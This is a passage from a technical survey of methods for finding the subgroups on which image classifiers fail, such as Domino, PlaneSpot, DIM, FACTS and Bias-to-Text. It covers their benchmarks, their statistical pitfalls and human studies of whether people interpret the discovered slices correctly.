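where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ its predicted label. The error weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. A low value favours slices of similar images, and a high value favours slices in which the network makes the same kind of prediction.

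In a hypothetical example, two slices of equal size contain only dogs. One starts with mostly black dogs, and the network labels 10% of the images in that slice "cat". The other starts with mostly white dogs, and the network labels 80% of the images in that slice "cat". Each photograph's embedding is 1,000 times more likely in the slice that matches the dog's colour. The table shows which slice each photograph is more likely to belong to, with the odds.

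| Photograph | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog labelled "cat" | Black dogs, 1,000 to 1 | Black dogs, 125 to 1 | White dogs, about 1 million to 1 |
| White dog labelled "dog" | White dogs, 1,000 to 1 | White dogs, 222 to 1 | Black dogs, about 3,400 to 1 |

The black dog's predicted label is eight times as common in the white-dog slice, which multiplies the dog's odds of being placed there by $8^\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the slices still group the dogs by fur colour. At $\gamma = 10$ the misclassified black dog moves into the white-dog slice and the correctly classified white dog moves out, so one slice holds the dogs the network labelled "cat" and the other holds those it labelled "dog". The first slice now has a higher error rate, but its dogs no longer share a fur colour.

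Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$ in their experiments. This value is less extreme than it looks here, because they worked with up to 128 dimensions, where one slice can easily fit an embedding millions of times better than another. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices have no theme and raising it if the network does well on them.

Domino forms 25 slices and returns those with the largest total difference between the shares of true and predicted labels. If a slice contains only dogs and the network labels 75% of them "cat", the difference is 0.75 for each label, or 1.5 in total. This ranking could miss a slice that was half dogs labelled "cat" and half cats labelled "dog", because the shares would match even though every prediction was wrong. Domino makes such mixtures unlikely by starting each slice from images that share a true label and share a predicted label, such as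 dogs labelled "cat". Spotlight uses only the loss, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on people judging the slices by eye. They created 1,235 test cases by altering existing datasets so that a network would do poorly on a known subgroup, then training a network on each. A case counted only if the network's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the subgroup than elsewhere. Of these cases, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

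The planted subgroups were of three types. In 202 cases, the subgroup was rare, making up 1–10% of its class. In 327 cases, it had an unusually high share of wrong labels. In the remaining 706 cases, the label correlated with another attribute, and the subgroup contained the images that did not follow the correlation, such as images of collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

Domino identified 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest even though each was large enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. The score may understate Domino's ability, because a trained network can have other blind spots that nobody planted. To rule this out, Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which they randomly distributed the errors outside the planted subgroups. Scores were often higher in these tests.

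Their more detailed measure was precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted subgroup. They scored each subgroup by its best-matching slice. A developer wouldn't know which slice that was, and a slice can score perfectly while containing only a small part of the subgroup.

On photographs, CLIP scored nearly 15 points higher than the trained network's own embedding. The gap was much smaller when the subgroup broke a correlation, which makes sense because a network that relies on an attribute has to encode it. For the trained networks, CLIP did no better than BiT, a general-purpose embedding learned from images alone, and its 9-point advantage over BiT appeared only with the simulated predictions. The improvement for trained networks therefore came from using a general-purpose embedding, and CLIP's training on text made no measurable difference.

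Sohoni and colleagues had also tried BiT, which gave much purer clusters for blond men. But on their other three datasets, GEORGE worked better overall with the network's own embedding.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how Domino forms slices by giving several methods the same embeddings. On photographs with rare or wrongly labelled subgroups, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. When the subgroup broke a correlation, Domino was beaten by a simple baseline that sorted the images by true and predicted label, so that all the dogs the network classified as cats formed one slice.

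That baseline does well because most of the errors in these cases come from the planted subgroup. For blind spots caused by a spurious feature, which made up 57% of the benchmark, a developer might therefore do just as well by looking through the errors of each type, but would still have to work out what the images had in common.

### Choosing a phrase for each slice

Domino can suggest the common theme, because CLIP's embedding covers words as well as images. It averages the embeddings of the images in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of a slice of white dogs would probably be "dog". It then picks the phrase $t$ from a prepared list with the highest value of

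$$z_t \cdot \left(\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}\right)$$

Each entry in the ImageNet list was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. The list for X-rays came from radiologists' reports.

On photographs, Domino's top phrase contained the planted subgroup's name, or a synonym, for 34.7% of rare subgroups, 41.0% of those that broke a correlation and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. The name was among the top ten phrases for about half or slightly more. These are good results for a list of thousands, but Domino can't return a phrase that isn't on the list. With the ImageNet list, it could at best describe a blind spot such as "white dogs in snow" as "white" or "snow". Later methods use captions and language models to write descriptions instead.

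### A line between right and wrong answers

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) simplify the search further. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the network labelled an image correctly. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, called the failure direction, runs from the images that are hardest for the network to those that are easiest.

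A linear classifier can fit errors well only if many of them share something, so its accuracy on new images indicates how consistent the errors are. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the class probably has no simple blind spot that CLIP can represent.

Jain and colleagues avoid the network's own embedding because the network may memorise rare training examples. Suppose a network learns to label faces "old" or "young" from photographs in which most of the old people are men. It may memorise the few old women and give them embeddings quite unlike those of old women in the test set, so old women would no longer form a consistent group.

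They tested this example on CelebA after strengthening the link between age and gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the linear classifiers flagged as errors. The failure directions picked out these groups more consistently than Domino, *Learning from Failure* or the network's own confidence did. The test suits the method, though, because each class had one planted blind spot.

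Jain and colleagues describe a failure direction by comparing it with the difference between two captions, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass" and "a photo of a cat". They choose the caption whose difference points furthest towards the errors. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they removed most of one subgroup from each of 20 classes. The method ranked the right caption first for 80% of the classes, but there were only five captions to choose from, so guessing would have given 20%.

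They also looked for blind spots that nobody had planted. A network trained on part of CIFAR-10 had trouble with white cats on grass and with black dogs, the reverse of this report's running example. In a set of chest X-rays labelled as free of effusion (fluid around the lungs), the hardest images were blurrier and darker. Many were taken from front to back, which gives a less clear image than back to front but doesn't require the patient to stand.

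In the X-ray data, front-to-back images made up 38% of the class and 55% of the network's errors, so the error rate was about 18% for these images and 9% for the other kind. Of the images that the linear classifier flagged, 60% were front-to-back, only slightly more than the 55% among the errors. The classifier mainly helped by ranking the images so that the most extreme ones looked alike, which made the pattern easier to notice.

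### Several failing subgroups in one class

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, object that the method can therefore distinguish only two broad groups, one the network handles well and one it handles badly. Their example is a ResNet-18 that was 54.6% accurate on the "aquatic mammals" class of CIFAR-100. It recognised only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales, so it averaged about 67% on dolphins, otters and seals.

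The easy end of the failure direction matched dolphins and otters, but the hard end matched neither beavers nor whales. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If dolphins and otters are at $(1, 0)$, beavers at $(-1, 1)$ and whales at $(-1, -1)$, the direction that best separates easy images from hard ones runs from right to left. Its hard end points between the beavers and the whales, where there may be no images.

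Their own method, DIM, looks for several directions. It uses partial least squares, which relates two sets of measurements. One set is the image's CLIP embedding $x$. The other is a list $z$ of facts about how the network treated the image. According to the appendix of *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, the list records whether the network was correct, its score and its loss after every pass through the training data, so 100 passes give 300 numbers. DIM then finds

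$$\max_{\|w\| = \|h\| = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top x)(h^\top z)\right]$$

Here $w$ is a direction in the embedding and $h$ is a combination of the facts in $z$. The average product is high if the images far along $w$ are also those that the network treated in the way $h$ describes. DIM subtracts what this pair of directions explains and repeats the calculation to get the next pair. Beavers and whales might have similar accuracy but different losses during training, which would let the method separate them. Principal component analysis does not use this information, so it might pick a direction such as the colour of the water because it varies a lot.

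DIM then groups the validation images by the direction on which each image scores highest and measures the network's accuracy on each group. The groups with the lowest accuracy are the candidate blind spots.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 and on Breeds, a part of ImageNet with 13 classes of 10 subgroups each. They called a subgroup biased if the network's accuracy on it was below the median for its class. By this definition, two of the five subgroups in each CIFAR-100 class are biased, as are five of the ten in each Breeds class. A method that picked the right number of subgroups at random would find 40% of the biased subgroups in CIFAR-100 and 50% in Breeds.

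| Method | Biased subgroups found, CIFAR-100 | Biased subgroups found, Breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 50% |
| Domino | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Failure directions | 45.0% | 46.1% |
| DIM with principal components | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| DIM | 57.5% | 61.5% |

DIM did best, but it was only modestly better than random choice. It found 23 of the 40 subgroups in CIFAR-100 that count as biased by this definition, and the version with principal components found 21, so most of DIM's advantage over the other methods on this dataset doesn't come from the training history. The definition also guarantees that every class has biased subgroups, even if the network does almost equally well on all of its subgroups. In that case, telling the biased subgroups from the others may be difficult and pointless.

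A second measure compared the directions with CLIP's embeddings of the subgroups' names. On CIFAR-100, DIM scored 22.97, Domino 12.20 and failure directions 3.06. The measure adds up the matches, so a method with five directions has an advantage over one with two. When limited to two directions, DIM still scored 9.9 against 3.1 for failure directions, which is better evidence for Zhang, Feng and colleagues' objection. They also gave DIM the number of subgroups to look for, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

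DIM claims that the network's training history meets Lin and colleagues' requirement for extra information. That history comes from the same images and labels, so it can't supply missing facts about how people collected them. It can help DIM find images that the network treats alike, but deciding whether their common feature is spurious still takes outside knowledge.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran an experiment on Hard ImageNet, a dataset of 15 classes with strong spurious features. They masked the object in each image and looked for groups that the network could still classify, a sign that it was relying on something else. For "dog sled", the groups included people skiing on snow and large numbers of dogs. ChatGPT summarised these themes from the text that accompanied similar images on the web. A person had to recognise that snow and dogs were spurious features for this class.

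## Testing whether discovery methods find real blind spots, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have mostly tested slice discovery methods by planting a subgroup and checking whether the method finds it, or by asking people whether a slice has a theme. Neither test can measure what share of a network's blind spots a method finds. Nobody has a complete list of a network's blind spots on real photographs, so a method can get credit for any plausible slice, and nobody can count the ones it missed. Compiling such a list would require measuring accuracy on every set of images that a person could describe, which Plumb and colleagues consider unrealistic. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a newer discovery method, points out that error slices have no ground truths and that there is no standardised way to evaluate methods.

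False alarms are just as hard to count, because a slice that matches no planted subgroup may still be a real blind spot.

### Images with known blind spots

Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem with SpotCheck, a test that uses computer-generated images. Each image shows some combination of squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background. The objects vary in size, colour (blue or orange) and texture (solid or striped). They train a ResNet-18 to predict whether an image contains a square.

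In SpotCheck, a blind spot is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as an orange striped square and some text on a speckled background. SpotCheck gives the wrong training label to every image in a blind spot and the right label to all others, so the network learns to mislabel only those images. The test labels are all correct. Plumb and colleagues confirmed that the networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so the networks can have few blind spots besides the planted ones.

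Different lists of blind spots can describe the same errors. If a network fails on every image with a circle or a striped object, "images with circles" and "striped images without circles" describe its errors exactly, but so do "striped images" and "solid images with circles". If the first pair were the expected answer, a method that returned the second would score lower despite being correct. SpotCheck prevents this by making any two blind spots in a network differ on at least two of the same features, but blind spots in real networks may not meet this condition.

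### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

To score a method, Plumb and colleagues match its slices to the true blind spots. They first calculate the precision of each slice for each blind spot:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images in the slice that lie inside the blind spot}}{\text{all images in the slice}}$$

A slice belongs to a blind spot if this precision is at least $\lambda_p$. The method has discovered the blind spot if the slices that belong to it together contain at least a share $\lambda_r$ of its images. Slices count together because a developer who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The two measures are then

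$$\text{DR} = \frac{\text{blind spots discovered}}{\text{all blind spots}}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{\text{slices that belong to no blind spot}}{\text{slices returned}}$$

where DR is the discovery rate and FDR the false discovery rate.

For example, a network might have two blind spots, one with 100 white dogs and one with 60 black cats, and a method might return four slices with no images in common:

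| Slice | White dogs | Black cats | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On the synthetic images, Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.8. Slices 1 and 2 then belong to the white dogs and together contain 85 of them, so the method discovers that blind spot. Slice 3 belongs to the black cats but contains only 27 of the 60, too few to count as discovered. Slice 4 has a precision of 0.5 for each blind spot, so it belongs to neither and counts as a false discovery, even though every image in it comes from a blind spot. The discovery rate is therefore 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/4.

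If the thresholds were 0.5, slice 4 would belong to both blind spots, and slices 3 and 4 would contain 37 of the 60 black cats. The same four slices would then have a discovery rate of 1 and a false discovery rate of 0. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that recall is sensitive to the matching rule in this way, and that earlier work mainly reports precision on a slice's most typical images, a measure that needs no threshold.

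### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues also introduced a discovery method of their own, PlaneSpot. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take the network's embedding of each image in the class.
2. Reduce each embedding to two numbers with scvis, a method originally used to identify cell types, which tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Add the network's confidence in the correct class as a third number, multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts.
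4. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these numbers.
5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32 and ranks ahead of a cluster of 300 images with 60 errors, which scores 0.2 × 60 = 12.

Clustering is generally easier with fewer dimensions. In three dimensions, nine numbers describe the centre and shape of a bell-shaped cluster. In the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's embedding, the same description takes more than 131,000 numbers, far too many to estimate from a blind spot of 50 images. But reducing the embedding to two numbers loses information, so unrelated groups may overlap.

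A developer can also plot a two-dimensional embedding and look for groups by eye. Plumb and colleagues did this for several large datasets and could see blind spots that earlier work had documented. Many of these blind spots formed small or oddly shaped groups that a standard clustering algorithm would probably not return.

### Results on synthetic images and photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with three other methods. Spotlight searches the network's embedding for a region of high loss, Domino clusters CLIP embeddings together with the true and predicted labels, and Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of an adversarially robust network. The test used 100 networks with one to three blind spots each, and every method could return up to ten slices. They chose each method's settings on 20 other networks.

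They then planted blind spots in networks trained on photographs from MS-COCO. In one example, the task was to detect animals and the blind spots were "zebras" and "elephants with people".

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
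| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out any network in which the method discovered nothing and count only as many of the highest-ranked slices as the discovery rate required.

All four methods did much worse on photographs, although Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for photographs because the networks may have had blind spots besides the planted ones. Only 65 of the 90 networks learned every planted blind spot, and the results cover those 65.

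Domino overtook Spotlight on the MS-COCO photographs. Further tests showed that this was partly due to Domino's CLIP embedding, which probably suits photographs better than coloured shapes because CLIP was trained on photographs.

The planted label errors may also favor methods that use the network's own embedding, as PlaneSpot and Spotlight do, because a network can learn these errors only by encoding the features that define each blind spot. A natural blind spot may involve a property that the embedding leaves out. Plumb and colleagues say they don't know whether planted blind spots differ from natural ones.

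### What makes a blind spot hard to find

Every method's discovery rate fell as the number of blind spots in a network rose from one to three. In many of the failures, the method merged several blind spots into one slice, like slice 4 in the example. A benchmark that plants only one subgroup in each network, as Domino's does, can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Blind spots defined by more features, which match fewer images, were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All the methods had trouble when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from other models, were more sensitive to which features defined a blind spot.

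On MS-COCO, Plumb and colleagues found that the more blind spots they planted, the less likely a network was to learn the specific ones. Specific blind spots made up 54% of those learned by networks with one planted blind spot and 40% of those learned by networks with three. To separate the effect of number from that of specificity, they ran further tests in which they changed one factor and held the other constant, and both effects remained. Domino discovered more than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad blind spot, such as "zebras", but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

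Two values of Spotlight's minimum size setting gave nearly identical average results but found different blind spots, so a network may not have one best value. A developer also can't tune the settings as the researchers did, because that requires knowing the blind spots in advance.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

SpotCheck compares sets of images, but a developer usually has to describe a slice in words before acting on it. Johnson and colleagues tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience.

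They trained a ResNet-18 on MS-COCO without planting any failures and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random, giving 60 slices in all. Each participant saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source was which. Three people described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

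Participants saw the top 20 photographs in a slice, with the errors marked. They wrote down a group they thought the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photographs that belonged to it. They also rated how hard the slice was to describe.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find candidate photographs of the object, then selected up to 40 that matched the description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. They tested only the 136 descriptions for which they found at least 15 matching photographs.

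The descriptions they checked were correct in 73% of cases for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The figure for random errors is high, presumably because people can guess some causes of failure from almost any set of errors. The same four researchers had developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

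The check can be wrong by chance. If the network recognises 70% of an object's photographs and a description makes no difference, its accuracy on a sample of 15 will still fall below 50% about 5% of the time. The researchers also took the matching photographs from the collection that the algorithms had searched. Some may have been the errors that suggested the description, which would make the description look more accurate than it was.

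Participants often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

People found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, compared with about nine in a random one. But the number of matches didn't predict whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' slices.

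A discovery method can report a blind spot that does not exist, as in this example adapted from Plumb and colleagues. A network recognises 90% of zebras, whether or not there are people in the photograph, so it gets 20 of 200 photographs of zebras with people wrong. An algorithm that looks for groups of similar images with many errors could return exactly those 20. They would all match the description "zebras with people", and the network's accuracy on them would be 0%, even though it does no worse on zebras with people than on other zebras.

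The slice is coherent, but it isn't a fair sample of the group it suggests. To test the description, a developer has to collect photographs that match it, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly. Several participants wanted to see more photographs than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to see how good the description was.

### Apparent blind spots that arise by chance

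Searching many groups creates another problem, because some will have more errors than average by chance. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on every kind of image, so it has no blind spots. A developer divides an evaluation set into 100 slices of 50 images each and flags any slice with accuracy of 80% or less.

A slice should have about five errors, and the chance that it has the ten or more needed to be flagged is 2.45%. Across 100 slices, the developer should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 92%. An algorithm that uses the errors to set slice boundaries can produce even more false alarms, because it in effect chooses from far more than 100 candidates.

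A held-out set corrects for this. The developer finds the slices in one set of images, then measures accuracy on matching images that were not used in the search. With 50 new images for each flagged slice, a false alarm has only a 2.45% chance of being flagged again. The expected number of false alarms falls from 2.45 to 0.06, or about one in every 17 searches. The new images also give a fairer estimate of accuracy, which will return to an average of 90% for the false alarms.

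A check on held-out data can also reject real blind spots. A blind spot where the model's true accuracy is 70% would pass this check 96% of the time, but that falls to 56% if the true accuracy is 80%.

Another option is to require stronger evidence for each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, so a 5% risk across 100 slices becomes 0.05% for each. A slice would then need at least 14 errors in 50 images, and a blind spot with a true accuracy of 80% would have that many only 11% of the time. A discovery method that uses errors to form its slices also violates the correction's assumptions, unless the developer applies the correction to a held-out set.

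Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often a discovery method reports false patterns and how often it misses real ones. They studied a language model's answers, but the statistical problem is the same for images. They repeatedly shuffled the errors among the questions, so any pattern they found had to be false. In a test with 115 questions and 41 candidate properties, their method selected at least one false pattern in 23% of the shuffles. A held-out check reduced this to 8.5%. In simulations with equally small samples, the method confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. Finding no blind spots in a small evaluation set is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

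### A held-out check on chest X-rays

A held-out check works only if the method can assign new images to slices without knowing which ones are errors. Domino uses the true and predicted labels to find slices. If it also used them to assign new images, it could put dogs that the classifier called "cat" into the high-error slice because they were errors, and the check would seem to confirm the slice.

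In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used Domino without the true labels to examine a network that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups from 22,263 images, then used another 22,281 to compare the network's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on the rest. The difference was significant for 11 of the 15 groups after a Bonferroni correction, so most of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

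But not all of the gaps indicate blind spots. The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, was also the only one with a significantly different AUC. The network had labelled almost every image in this group positive, so it was right about 98% of the patients with cardiomegaly and only 2% of those without it. The accuracy of such a group is roughly the share of its patients who have the condition. Any network that makes false positives could produce a group like this, because the modified method still uses the network's predictions and can collect positive ones into one group.

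In another, more informative group, accuracy was 76% and pacemakers were unusually common, which suggests a visible feature that a radiologist could investigate. Bissoto and colleagues also planted two artefacts, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and the method separated all four combinations of them. As in SpotCheck, they made the planted features influential, so this test was easier than finding a natural blind spot.

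### Whether the ranking held

PlaneSpot came first in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests, but later comparisons don't support that ranking. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) repeated part of SpotCheck and reported a discovery rate of 0.85 and a false discovery rate of 0.07 for PlaneSpot, and better results for its own method. Its averages for Spotlight and Domino are identical to Plumb and colleagues', so they may not be new measurements.

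*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the methods on the benchmark published with Domino and also tested a new one, MCSD. MCSD links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and looks for a set of images with high loss and many links. The table gives precision-at-10, which covers only a slice's ten most typical images.

| Planted subgroup | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
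|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a correlation | 47.4% | 36.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Rare | 61.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Has wrong labels | 60.6% | 51.7% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came last every time. This may be partly because the benchmark plants one subgroup in each network, whereas PlaneSpot's advantage over Domino on photographs came from networks with several blind spots. Yu and colleagues also focus on the single worst slice from each method, while SpotCheck allowed ten. Unlike the discovery rate, precision-at-10 doesn't reward a method for finding the rest of a blind spot.

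*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods on four datasets, each with two known blind spots. The paper's own method works only on networks that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and use these to choose the class. The comparison on ordinary networks therefore excludes it, which makes that part less open to bias in its favour.

On the ordinary networks, Domino's precision-at-10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 across the datasets, and GEORGE's from 0.33 to 0.64. HiBug2, which checks combinations of named attributes, scored between 0.25 and 0.60. It scored higher than Domino on one dataset, but not significantly. Spotlight scored between 0 and 0.25, about as low as k-means. Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because high loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. Unsuitable settings could also have contributed,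 since Spotlight's results depended heavily on its settings in SpotCheck. Konforti and colleagues did not test PlaneSpot.

Domino did better than Spotlight in all three comparisons that used photographs, but worse on SpotCheck's synthetic images. PlaneSpot's ranking is less certain. It beat Domino when Plumb and colleagues planted several blind spots, but lost to it in the human study and on Domino's benchmark. A developer can't know beforehand how many blind spots a network has, so these results don't settle which of the two to use. Domino has the better record so far on ordinary photographs, but people who used it still reached the wrong conclusion about a quarter of the time.

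## Describing failures in words, 2023 to 2026

A developer who is given a slice of photographs still has to work out what the failure is, and the people in Johnson and colleagues' study often disagreed about that. A statement such as "the network fails on dogs indoors" is easier to check, because anyone can collect photographs of dogs indoors and measure accuracy on them. Konforti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog photographs, in which most of the dogs were outdoors and most of the cats were indoors. The network recognised 96% of the dogs outdoors but only 76% of the dogs indoors.

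Domino could already describe a slice in words, but only by forming the slice first and then picking a phrase from a fixed list. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, object that many automatic descriptions don't match any real failure, such as "mammoth", which Domino suggested for a bird classifier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, blame the clusters, which are often incoherent because an embedding mixes several properties. Most newer methods therefore bring in words before they group images.

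### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from the images of one class that a network misclassified. Their method, Bias-to-Text, has three steps:

1. Write a caption for each image with ClipCap, an automatic captioning model.
2. Extract up to 20 common keywords or short phrases from the captions.
3. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.

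The score for a keyword $a$ is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the average cosine between the CLIP embedding of the keyword and those of the images. In the white dog example, captions of the dogs labelled "cat" might contain "dog" and "white". "Dog" fits every dog about equally well, so it scores close to 0. If "white" has an average similarity of 0.25 with the misclassified dogs and 0.22 with the others, it scores 0.03. (The published scores go above 3, although two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so Kim and colleagues evidently multiplied them by a constant.)

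The method's tests mainly used ResNet-50 classifiers, which are CNNs. For a network that recognised blond hair, the misclassified blond people produced the keyword "man" with a score of 1.06, while "actress" scored −1.63. Another network learned to tell water birds from land birds on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Most of the water birds in the dataset are on water. The misclassified water birds produced the keywords "bamboo forest" and "forest", and "bird" scored close to 0.

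Both of these biases were already well known. The method also found less familiar ones in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes. The keyword for misclassified stoves was "fire", and the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark rooms. The search takes little computing time. Captioning almost 20,000 faces took about half an hour on one graphics card, and scoring the keywords took 33 seconds.

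Kim and colleagues then checked whether high-scoring keywords pick out images that the network gets wrong. For water birds, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure of accuracy on the images that best fit each keyword. This is weaker support than it looks, because the two numbers would be correlated for almost any keywords. The accuracy measure is an AUC for how well similarity to the keyword separates correct predictions from errors, and the score is the difference in average similarity between the same two sets.

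Retraining provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues used CLIP and the keywords to sort the training images into groups, then retrained each network to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% for blond hair and from 62.6% to 90.7% for birds. Networks retrained with human group labels reached 90.0% and 89.9%, so the keywords worked as well as the labels on these two datasets. The researchers knew both biases when they wrote the prompts for CLIP, which probably helped.

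A keyword can also expose wrong labels. In ImageNet, the keyword "bee" came up for images labelled "fly" that the classifier had called "bee". Some of them did show bees, so the classifier was right about those.

### Exaggerating the spurious feature

Bias-to-Text needs misclassified images, and a network with a mild bias may not produce many. FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice), a 2023 method from Yenamandra and colleagues, makes the bias stronger before looking for it.

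To amplify the bias, FACTS trains a network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to favour easily learned features. If most of the dogs in the training set are outdoors, this network should rely even more on the background and misclassify most of the dogs indoors. FACTS then clusters the images in an embedding space, where the dogs indoors should now be easier to separate, and describes the clusters in words.

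The main test used NICO++, which has categories such as birds and plants in contexts such as grass and water. The researchers paired each category with one context in 75%, 90% or 95% of cases and trained ResNet-50 networks. FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.62 at the three levels. Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, and Jain and colleagues' failure directions scored 0.19 at every level. *GH-ESD*, by researchers at Apple, collected these figures from earlier papers.

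On two simpler datasets, Domino did as well as FACTS, scoring 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA. The perfect score on Waterbirds is probably partly due to the official validation set, which has equal numbers of birds on each background. When Konforti and colleagues resampled that set so that only about 5% of each class was on the unusual background, Domino scored 0.53 for an ordinary ResNet-18. Precision figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the evaluation set the blind spot takes up.

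Like *Learning from Failure*, FACTS assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Its slices also describe a network whose bias has been deliberately exaggerated. The network that the developer plans to use may depend on the background much less, so the developer still has to measure that network's accuracy on dogs indoors.

### Listing the properties before grouping

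In another approach, people or a language model first list properties that might matter. Software then tags every image with them, and an algorithm looks for combinations of tags on which the network does badly. Chen and colleagues call this "tag-then-slice". Two early examples, both from 2023, are AdaVision, which keeps a person involved in the search, and HiBug, which gets its properties from ChatGPT.

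Konforti and colleagues describe HiBug2, the successor to HiBug, as checking all combinations of up to three tags and keeping those on which accuracy is below the dataset average. For dogs, the tags might describe place, fur colour and pose, and one combination would be "white, indoors, lying down". Every slice therefore comes with a readable description.

With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 40 single tags, 760 pairs and 9,120 triples. Even if the network had no blind spots, thousands of these combinations could fall below the average by chance, so the results should be checked on held-out data.

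Chen and colleagues point out that these methods are also limited to failures that appear in the evaluation set. They built their own system to study image generators, where this is less of a problem because researchers can request any combination they want to test.

### Testing hypotheses from a language model

Tags also describe relationships poorly. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify who or what is hidden, whereas "bicycle partly hidden by a person" does. Some newer methods have a language model propose statements like this, which they then test on images.

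LADDER (2025), by Ghosh and colleagues, scores images by how well they match each hypothesis. It then fine-tunes a separate classifier for each slice, using the images that match best and worst, and combines the classifiers' predictions. When the Apple team ran LADDER on NICO++, its precision-at-10 was 0.32, 0.52 and 0.54 at the three levels, lower than FACTS each time. A competing team produced these results, so they may understate LADDER's performance.

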